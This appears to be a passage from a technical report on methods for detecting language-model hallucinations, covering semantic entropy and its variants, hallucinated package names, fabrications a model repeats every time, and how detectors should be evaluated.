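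Some answers agree only in part. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

For short answers about people, the researchers used a looser rule that would have avoided this mistake. Two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. But the result can then depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and join its group, so the entropy is 0 even though the dates contradict each other. If "1 October 1998" comes first and "3 March 1998" second, they form separate groups, "1998" joins the first group, and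 the entropy is 0.64 nats.

Other answers have the same form and nearly the same words but differ in the one filler that matters. In the cancer drug example from earlier, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D differ by one letter. A good entailment model should recognise them as contradictory, but a general measure of similarity may not, and some studies use one. For a method that would work in many languages, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converted each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose similarity exceeded 0.75, where the maximum is 1. "She was born in Copenhagen in 1951" and "She was born in Copenhagen in 1948" could easily pass that threshold. The more closely a model's answers follow a script, the less of the text the fillers occupy, and the more easily this kind of grouping can miss a contradiction.

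### One question for each slot

Whole biographies are harder to group than sentences. If one accurate biography of Marie Curie mentions her daughters and another leaves them out, the second doesn't imply the first, so they go into different groups. Ten accurate biographies could therefore form ten groups and score 2.30 nats, the same as ten invented ones. Ten biographies of Falkbjerg that differed only in her birthday would also score 2.30 nats, and the score would not show that the birthday was the problem.

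The earlier split of entropy into form and fillers explains this. Differences in what a biography includes belong to the form and are usually harmless. The evidence of fabrication is in the fillers, but the score combines all the fillers and the form into one number. Resampling a single sentence doesn't solve the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence was often about a different topic, such as the person's family instead of their profession.

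They therefore turned each claim into questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, the procedure was:

1. A language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
2. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
3. A program calculates the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
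4. The program averages the entropy over the six questions.

If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program gave that question the maximum entropy. Otherwise, repeated refusals could have looked like agreement.

A question such as "When was she born?" fixes the form of the answer, so almost all the entropy comes from a single filler, the date. If Falkbjerg's biography gives her birthday as 14 March 1951 and three new answers each give a different date, the four answers form four groups and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Her doctorate in chemistry is equally false, but the test would still miss it because all four answers would probably agree.

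Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions was the main source of errors. Because the method averages entropy across questions, a bad question can hide uncertainty about a claim. If a second question about the birthday were "In which century was she born?", its entropy would be 0, and the average of the two would fall to 0.69 nats.

The prompt for the new answers also included the biography up to that point, which could hide some fabrications. Suppose the biography already says that Falkbjerg was born and went to school in Copenhagen. GPT-4 might then name the University of Copenhagen every time because it fits those earlier inventions, although it would have named several universities without that text. Leaving out the earlier text would better test what the model has learned about her, but would make some questions ambiguous.

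The procedure had a higher AUROC than two alternatives, an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But after each method had removed the 20% of claims it rated most suspicious, the claims that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate. The test included only 45 false claims about 21 people, so small differences between the methods mean little. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 18 short answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography in this test, and the questions must be written too. Bouchard and colleagues later got poor results with only one question per claim, so asking fewer questions to reduce the computation may not work well.

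### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Several researchers have tried to reduce the number of samples that semantic entropy requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics, and needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) needs the extra samples only during training.

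A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To train one, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many questions and calculated the semantic entropy of each set. They labelled the entropy high or low, which didn't require knowing the correct answers. The probe learned to predict this label from the model's activity at a single token.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well using the model's activity at the end of the question, before it had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ and may be misleading. That dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and therefore low entropy, so a probe could do well just by recognising that kind of question.

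In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to something about the model's uncertainty as well as to the type of question.

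The probes detected wrong answers about as well as similar probes trained on right and wrong answers when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new sets of questions they did better, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.11 higher on average for short answers from three smaller models. They still did worse than sampling ten answers, and they share that method's main weakness. A question that always gets the same false answer has low semantic entropy, so the probe is trained to label it as low-entropy.

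### Degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different groups, so it treats "1998" as being as different from "1 October 1998" as it is from "2005". *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the groups with a table of similarities between answers, then calculates the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that measure how much independent variation the table contains.

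For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, s is 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69 nats, as it would be for two groups. If they mean the same thing, s is 1 and the entropy is 0. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable table, their measure gives exactly the same result as semantic entropy, so their measure is the more general one.

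Whether this helps with fillers depends on how the table measures similarity. Nikitin and colleagues first run the entailment model in both directions and add the two scores, counting 1 if one answer implies the other, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. A year and a full date within it would get 1.5 out of 2, while two different birthdays would get 0. A further step makes answers more similar if they are linked through other answers. The method can therefore treat the BSkyB answers as nearly the same while treating 1951 and 1948 as different.

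With Llama 2 70B, the new measure beat semantic entropy on all five sets of questions that Farquhar and colleagues used. The AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ and from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. With Falcon 40B, the new measure was better on four of the five. P(True) also beat semantic entropy on four of the five with Llama 2 70B, although it had been far behind in the 2024 averages. This may be partly because P(True) improves with model size, as Farquhar and colleagues noticed. Nikitin and colleagues also used a smaller entailment model than GPT-3.5, and poorer grouping would have hurt semantic entropy but not P(True).

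*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the candidates for a single token. Suppose a model has written "$1," as the start of a price and gives similar probabilities to "699" and "499". At most one of these fillers is right. If it has written "$1,699 with" and gives similar probabilities to "an" and "the", it is only choosing a wording. Ordinary token entropy can be equally high in both cases.

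Dentan and colleagues tell the cases apart without an entailment model by counting which tokens appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Candidates with the same neighbours, such as two prices, can usually replace each other in a sentence, so their program treats them as contradictory. A token gets a high score only if the model gives substantial probability to several contradictory candidates. The program then combines the token scores into a score for each claim.

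In tests on 16 models and four languages, the method came a close second overall to an earlier one that uses an entailment model, and was at least eight times faster. It did best on the claims it rated most suspicious. Over the range where a detector catches up to a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the method's flags were correct, compared with 69% for the earlier method.

For Falkbjerg's birthplace, this approach can reveal uncertainty that sampling misses. If the model gives Copenhagen a probability of 0.6 and Aarhus 0.2, the probabilities show both candidates even if every sampled answer happens to be Copenhagen. But like other measures based on token entropy, this approach becomes less useful as the default answer gets stronger.

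### When all the answers fall into one group

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to deal directly with errors that a model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy is 0 when all the samples have the same meaning, whether the answer is true or false. They report that in some sets of questions, nearly half of these repeated answers were wrong.

Ma and colleagues use logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between scores but loses their overall level. For example, logits of 10 and 8 give two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 3 and 1. Ma and colleagues suggest that the overall level is useful because logits tend to be higher on material the model saw often in training. They define the energy of a token as its logit with the sign reversed, average this over each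 answer, and combine the averages within each group of answers. Higher energy means the answer is more suspicious.

The method was tested on TriviaQA and a set of questions in Chinese. The last column of the table covers only questions whose samples all fell into one group, where semantic entropy necessarily has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, one group only |
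|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

So logits contain a little information about repeated errors, but this may not carry over to other models. Standard training depends only on a model's probabilities, which stay the same when the same amount is added to every logit, so it doesn't require the overall level of the logits to reflect knowledge.

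### How does it compare in 2026?

The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that the choice between sampling and trained classifiers depends on whether there are labelled answers to similar questions. They tested SAPLMA on BioASQ after training it either on BioASQ itself or on three sets of general questions. They also tested their own classifier, which removes the part of the answer's internal representation that points in the same direction as the question's. This is meant to make it depend less on the subject. The AUROCs on BioASQ were:

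| Model | SINdex, ten samples | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on other questions | New classifier, trained on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.814 | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.775 |

SINdex needs no training, and on all four models it did better than either classifier trained on other questions. The new classifier came close, though, and took less than 2% of the computation needed to generate an answer. On TriviaQA, sampling did much worse. With Qwen3 14B, SINdex scored 0.657, while SAPLMA, trained on TriviaQA, scored 0.855.

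Semantic entropy can work poorly on very small models. In Cherif's tests, it tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The tests covered only 600 answers and provide little evidence about larger models, but they are a reason to check a detector on the model in question before relying on it.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that semantic entropy and token probabilities catch different mistakes, and combines them using the answers already sampled to compute semantic entropy. The combination can flag some false answers that keep the same meaning across samples, if the model gave their wording low probability. False answers with consistent meaning and high token probabilities remain difficult to detect.

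## Why do some fabrications come back the same every time, and what still catches them?

If ten biographies of Inger Falkbjerg, the invented chemist, all give Copenhagen as her birthplace, sampling again won't show that the model made the birthplace up. A detector needs some other source of information, and which source to use depends partly on why the model repeats itself.

### Post-training can make answers more alike

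Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, put 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B ten times each at temperature 1. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them must be 0.500. The average token entropy of a single answer still varied across these questions and had an AUROC of 0.603.

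The 40% includes true answers. In one of Liu's examples, all ten replies about eating watermelon seeds correctly say that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. So 40% is the share of questions on which sampling can't help, and the share of stable fabrications must be smaller.

To test whether post-training was responsible, Liu compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 of the questions. Ten answers from the base version formed 9.26 groups on average, and ten from the post-trained version formed 3.58. The share of questions with only one group differed widely between models:

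| Model | Questions with one group of answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base version | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.5% |

Zephyr's developers also released its intermediate versions. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In theory, DPO multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where r is a reward inferred from the preferences and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, a slight preference can make a likely answer nearly certain. If two answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, or odds of 3 to 1, and the first earns 0.2 more reward, the odds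 are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and become about 22 to 1.

Real training may stop well short of that target. Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is an increase from three questions to eight out of 200. Tulu 3 also went through DPO, with different data and a further stage of training, and ended with one such question.

The figures also depend heavily on how a program groups the answers. Liu's main method counts the pairs of adjacent characters that two answers share, regardless of meaning. "Born in 1951" and "born in 1948" share eight of their twelve distinct pairs, a similarity of 0.67. The threshold was 0.4, so these contradictory answers would go in the same group. Comparing numerical representations of the answers instead raised the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 40% to 79%. For Mistral 7B, that share was 1.0% of 200 questions with character pairs and 78%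 of 50 questions with numerical representations.

Entailment models, which semantic entropy normally uses, put all of a question's answers in one group far less often. On the same 200 questions for Qwen3-14B, three entailment models did this for 6% to 9%, compared with 28.5% for the main method. Semantic entropy based on them still had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51. More than 90% of these questions had several groups, so identical answers can't be the main reason it failed. The entailment models often separated paraphrases, which would make the entropy less informative. Many misconceptions may also produce as much variation as the truth does.

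Keeping answers short also makes them more alike. When Liu raised the length limit from 40 tokens to 200, the share of 50 questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8%. Post-training clearly made Qwen's answers more alike, but some of that similarity is in the wording, and other models show much less of it.

### Errors the model is sure of

A model can be confident in a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected quiz and search questions that a model answered correctly over several attempts, then added text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test. With the added text, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

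The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the "certain" side of the threshold. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), tested more kinds of prompt and found a similar range, 9% to 43%.

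Any imperfect threshold misclassifies some errors, so these percentages could just reflect noise. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the child prompt and the Alice-and-Bob prompt produced confident errors on the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the two sets of high-probability errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3%. Both overlaps are well above chance, which suggests that the model is more likely to make confident errors on some questions than on others.

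Post-training made the problem worse here too. Under the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

Simhi and colleagues deliberately included only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked plainly, so these errors are not default fillers in the usual sense. Their results show that low semantic entropy is poor evidence of truth, but a user could expose many of these errors by changing the prompt. The model would still give the same birthplace for Falkbjerg after such a change.

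### Package names that keep coming back

Invented software packages are a closer parallel to Falkbjerg's birthplace. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name, upload malicious code under it, and wait for someone to install it.

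Joseph Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had led models to invent package names, ten times each. Socket, a software security company, reports that 43% of the invented names came back in all ten reruns. A name that a model nearly always gives is more likely to appear in the first run than a rare one. The 43% therefore applies to the invented names that users tend to see, and the share would be lower among all the names a model might ever invent.

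Random sampling explains only a small part of the problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that, on average, 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. When the models always chose the most likely token, the figure was still 19.3%. Most of the invented packages therefore seem to be the models' most likely output, as one would expect of a strong default.

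Different models also invent the same names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put nearly 40,000 of Spracklen's programming questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 42% of the false mentions. (Names that models invent often are naturally more likely to appear in all five lists.)

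Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which models then learn as its real name. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, programmers using the web framework Ember write "@ember/service" in their code. A model may put that name in an install command because it has the form of a package name, but it is part of the main Ember package and can't be installed separately.

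Only the overextended convention is script completion in this report's sense. A name copied from a faulty tutorial is an error the model learned, and it can be just as stable. More than half of the 104 names differ by one character from the name of a registered package, which could mean that models reproduce real names with small errors. But the two registries contain about five million names, so some near matches will be accidental.

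### One fabrication makes the next more likely

In a long answer, the details a model invents early become part of the prompt for later ones. If it invents Copenhagen as a person's birthplace, that can also determine which university it names. This leaves less variation to detect by sampling the answer repeatedly.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in long answers by four Qwen3 models. A version of Claude with web search judged whether each claim was true. The table compares the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it.

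| Model | Semantic entropy, first | Semantic entropy, follow-on | Number of first claims | Number of follow-on claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for follow-on claims than for first claims, although there were nearly four times as many follow-on claims. The smallest model raised that ratio considerably, since it produced six follow-on claims for every first one, while the largest produced about two.

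Some subjects are harder than others, so false claims would cluster even if none of them caused the next. Chakrabarti partly allowed for this by looking at answers that contained both true and false claims. The smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, and the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.71 times as likely. For the larger model, 29% of the claims that followed a true claim were false, which implies about 50% of those that followed a false one. Some parts of an answer can still be harder than others, so the earlier mistake may not explain all of this difference.

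The entropy figures leave out true claims, so they are limited evidence of how well entropy detects false ones. If semantic entropy also falls by 30% for true claims later in an answer, it may still distinguish false claims from true ones as well as before. An AUROC for follow-on claims alone would show whether it does.

The paper's title refers to another result, that the rate of false claims rises more steeply over the course of an answer in larger models. The rise is measured relative to the starting rate, and small models started too high to rise much. In biographies by Qwen3 0.6B, about 97% of claims were false at the start. The rate for Qwen3 32B started at about 14% and roughly tripled, to around 45%. Qwen3 32B was still far more accurate throughout.

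If a later claim depends on an earlier mistake, checking the claim in a new conversation should help. Chakrabarti cites 2024 work by Muru Zhang and colleagues on models that defend an early mistake they could recognise as false in isolation. Asked in new conversations where Falkbjerg studied, a model might name several universities. But it might still say Copenhagen if that was its default answer before it wrote anything about her.

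### What happens when someone rewords the question?

Kim and colleagues measured how many errors persist through changes like these, using the rewording test by which they define confabulation. They gave quiz questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with 30 rewordings of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. When the model got the original question wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer in 62% of cases. In 36%, every answer was wrong and none expressed uncertainty. In the other 2%, no answer was right, but at least one expressed uncertainty.

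The researchers then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of errors that persisted through every variation without any expressed uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So one of the easiest remedies for a persistent error is to tell the model it can answer "I don't know".

A few rewordings are often not enough to get the right answer. Among questions that Gemma answered correctly under at least one rewording, the median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was 17%. If each rewording had an independent 17% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one right answer would be 31% with two rewordings and 84% with ten. Kim and colleagues likewise found that about ten rewordings were enough to classify most errors reliably.

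They tested 14 methods of detecting or correcting hallucinations, and seven of the detectors relied on signs of uncertainty. The detectors saw only the original question. The invitation to say "I don't know" affected how the researchers classified the errors, which is why it changed the results:

| | Persistent, never doubted | Fixed by some variation | Never right, uncertainty admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
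| Average score, no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model admitted uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they don't define an admission of uncertainty as a hallucination. But on many of these questions, the model admitted uncertainty only because it was invited to. It had answered the original question wrongly and without any sign of doubt, so a warning would have been useful to someone reading that answer.

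The 50.4% miss rate is an average over seven detectors that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. It applies to only 4% of the errors, so these misses amount to about 2% of all errors. Errors that some variation could fix were 64% of the total, and the detectors missed 35.9% of them, or about 23% of all errors. Most undetected mistakes in this test were therefore ones that rewording could expose.

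Not all persistent errors are stable fabrications. A model that gives a different wrong birthday every time also fails every variation, but sampling would catch it. Because the persistent errors include cases like this, the detectors could do worse on errors that keep the same content than the table suggests.

### Uncertainty that sampling misses

A model's token probabilities can show doubt that doesn't appear in ten samples, but they show less of it as a default gets stronger. This probably explains why token entropy did only slightly better than guessing on the questions with one group of answers. Its results on TruthfulQA were also inconsistent. Liu reports an AUROC of 0.571 or 0.599 for Qwen3-14B over all the questions, depending on how a program marked the answers, and figures as low as 0.490 in other experiments. In half of the categories Liu analysed, wrong answers tended to have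 lower token entropy than right ones.

Token entropy worked better on maths, with an AUROC of 0.724 on GSM8K. But answer length alone scored 0.849, and adding entropy hardly improved on that. Entropy is worth calculating when the token probabilities are available, because it takes almost no extra computation, but it can't rule out a stable fabrication.

The model's internal activity is more promising because it may show whether a name is familiar. The features Ferrando and colleagues found for unknown items respond to the name, not to how varied the possible answers are. Such a feature could be active for Falkbjerg even if the model were almost certain to write "Copenhagen". Probes trained to predict semantic entropy lack this advantage because semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

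Kim and colleagues found that, among detectors based on uncertainty, those that read the model's internal activity were best at catching persistent errors, and those that relied on its stated uncertainty were worst. This gives some support for using internal signals, but each group contained only a few methods, tested on two fairly small models.

Detectors that use internal signals can also partly measure text length instead of hallucination. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) studied detectors based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Controlling for text length lowered their AUROC by as much as 0.28. The paper's best measure was still useful after this correction, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84.

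However, the attention pattern that accompanied false answers changed from one benchmark to another. False answers in HaluEval went with attention concentrated on a few tokens, while in MedHallu, a medical benchmark, they went with attention spread too thinly. A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on one kind of question would score 0.30 on another if the pattern reversed completely. Dahlem and colleagues conclude that users need some labelled answers to determine which pattern indicates an error and to set the threshold.

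### Can a second model help?

A second model may know a fact that the first one lacks, or have a different default. Chakrabarti compares the probability p that the writing model gives to each possible token with the probability q that a stronger reference model gives it:

δ = ln p − ln q

Suppose a real but little-known chemist was born in Aarhus. The writing model gives Copenhagen a probability of 0.9 and Aarhus 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Then δ is 1.10 for Copenhagen and −1.95 for Aarhus. Weighted by the writing model's probabilities, δ has a mean of 0.79 and a variance of 0.83. If the reference model also gave 0.9 and 0.1, both would be zero. The writing model's entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, so entropy can't be used to detect the disagreement.

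Chakrabarti used this comparison to change what the model wrote. When the models disagreed strongly, a program reduced the probability of tokens whose δ was far from the average, while keeping the average the same. In six models from three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims from the rest of the answer, using the best setting for each model. The stronger model has to run alongside the weaker one at every token, and anyone able to run both might prefer to let the stronger model write the answer. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit for practical methods.

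Comparing finished answers is simpler, and it worked well for Naser's academic references because invented titles rarely match. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true if models have stronger defaults, as when they recognise one another's invented concepts in the multiple-choice tests described earlier.

Churilov compared the package names invented by pairs of models, dividing the number of names both models invented by the number of distinct names invented by either. The average overlap was 0.219, which means that if both models invented equally many names, about 36% of one model's names would also be invented by the other. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, the overlap was 0.342, or about half of each model's names under the same assumption.

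These lists combine thousands of prompts, so they don't show how often two models invent the same name in reply to the same question. That rate could be lower. But shared names tend to be the ones models mention most often, so counting each name once understates how often users see them. Checking with a second model would catch many invented packages, but a package may not exist even if all five models name it.

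### Looking it up

Outside sources can expose a fabrication that the model repeats every time, and they can also correct it, which a warning alone can't do. Of the methods Kim and colleagues tested, only those that used outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the persistent errors, and those methods corrected only about 20% of the errors they detected. A source helps only if it contains the missing fact and the model uses it.

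A program can check package names against the registry itself, which is about as good a reference as any detector could have because it is complete, public and current. Even so, Churilov had to correct earlier results that relied on an outdated list and counted some correct code as false. A simple search can miss a package that exists, because Python programmers sometimes install a package under one name and refer to it in their code by another.

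The opposite mistake, accepting a malicious package because its name is in the registry, is more dangerous. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. A registry check made while the malware was online would have found that the package existed. To catch such packages, a program also has to check who published them and what they do.

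## How should a detector be tested and used?

A detector's AUROC depends partly on how researchers decided which answers were false. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. The score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each text that this series covers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers then count an answer as false if it scores below a cut-off such as 0.3.

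Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The shared word makes up all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer, so the word-overlap score is 2 × 1 × 1/6 ÷ (1 + 1/6), or 0.29, and the correct answer counts as false. If the reference is "Copenhagen in 1951", the wrong answer "Copenhagen in 1948" scores 0.67 and counts as correct. Word overlap is therefore a poor way to label scripted fabrications, in which a false filler may be the only wrong word in a standard phrase.

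### Long answers and bad labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgement on 200 answers by Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L's agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.14, while a language model acting as judge scored 0.72. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller in a random sample.

Some detectors scored very differently depending on the choice of labels. On one set of questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the model judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure; relative to the higher figure, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same answers, but with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy's average over three sets of questions hardly changed.

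Labelling errors don't always favour one detector over another. Suppose that half the answers are false, and a program mislabels a random 10% of the true answers and a random 10% of the false ones. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of 0.74 (0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1). The same formula would move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, so the best detector would still rank first.

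The ranking can change if the labels and the detector make related mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows that answer length is one cause. A detector based on the probability of a whole answer tends to flag long answers, and ROUGE-L tends to label them false. Agreeing with the labels then raises the detector's score, even where both are wrong.

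In their tests, length alone competed well with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from numerical representations of the text, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful with a model judge. For Mistral 7B, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. So false answers can really be longer, at least for some models and prompts. A study should report the score for length alone, so that readers can see how much its detector adds.

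A language model is usually a better judge than ROUGE-L, but it can share mistakes with a detector too, especially if the same model is used for both. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. They did this with 450 answers, each marked by four people.

### Mistakes made to order

Researchers also need enough false answers to test a detector. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) divide test sets by where the mistakes come from. Natural mistakes arise in ordinary use. Semi-natural mistakes are also the model's own, but researchers make them more likely, for example by withholding a passage the model needs. For synthetic mistakes, somebody plants them in a text or asks a model to write them.

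Synthetic mistakes can make detection look much easier than it is, as HaluEval's high scores suggested earlier. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that comparing the wording of HaluEval's answers gave an AUROC of 0.98, without any information from inside a model. The paper's own detector, which reads a model's internal activity, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Some of the paper's other conclusions are less secure. It states that no method scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of natural mistakes, but its main table gives one method 0.78.

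Planting mistakes is still useful because natural ones are fairly rare, differ between models and cost a lot to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 14 language models to find planted mistakes and report that the models' scores correlated strongly with how well they found natural ones. This supports using planted mistakes to rank detectors, but every score could still be higher than it would be on natural mistakes. Training two models on planted mistakes made them better at finding mistakes in Chinese text from other sources and worse at finding them in English text.

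In a more encouraging case, *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors only on mistakes planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews. The best detector found all 20 of the reviewers' genuine errors, though with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as about 86%. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without such errors, which is about 250 reviews if each error was in a different review. So only about 7% of its flags were correct.

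### When most claims are true

When false claims are rare, a detector can flag more true claims than false ones. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and a detector is right 80% of the time on both true and false claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 20% of the 950 true claims, which is 190. Of the 230 claims it flags, 40, or 17%, are false.

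A detector that correctly classified 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones would be better than most of those described so far. Its AUROC would be about 0.88 if the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.79 on short answers corresponds to classifying about 72% of each kind correctly. If 5% of claims were false, about 12% of the claims semantic entropy flagged would actually be false.

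The assumption of 5% is realistic for some models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of incorrect claims as 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. The share also depends on the task. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, it ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models in a test that used biographies. The table shows what would happen with the same detector, right 80% of the time on both kinds:

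| Text to check | Share that is false | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by gpt-5-thinking in ChatGPT | 4.5% | 16% |
| Claims by GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 12.9% | 37% |
| Biographies by the least accurate of the seven models | 37.7% | 71% |
| GPT-3 biographies in the original SelfCheckGPT test (sentences) | 73% | 92% |

AUROC would be the same in every row, because it doesn't depend on how rare false claims are. A detector can therefore do well in a published test and still give mostly false alarms in use.

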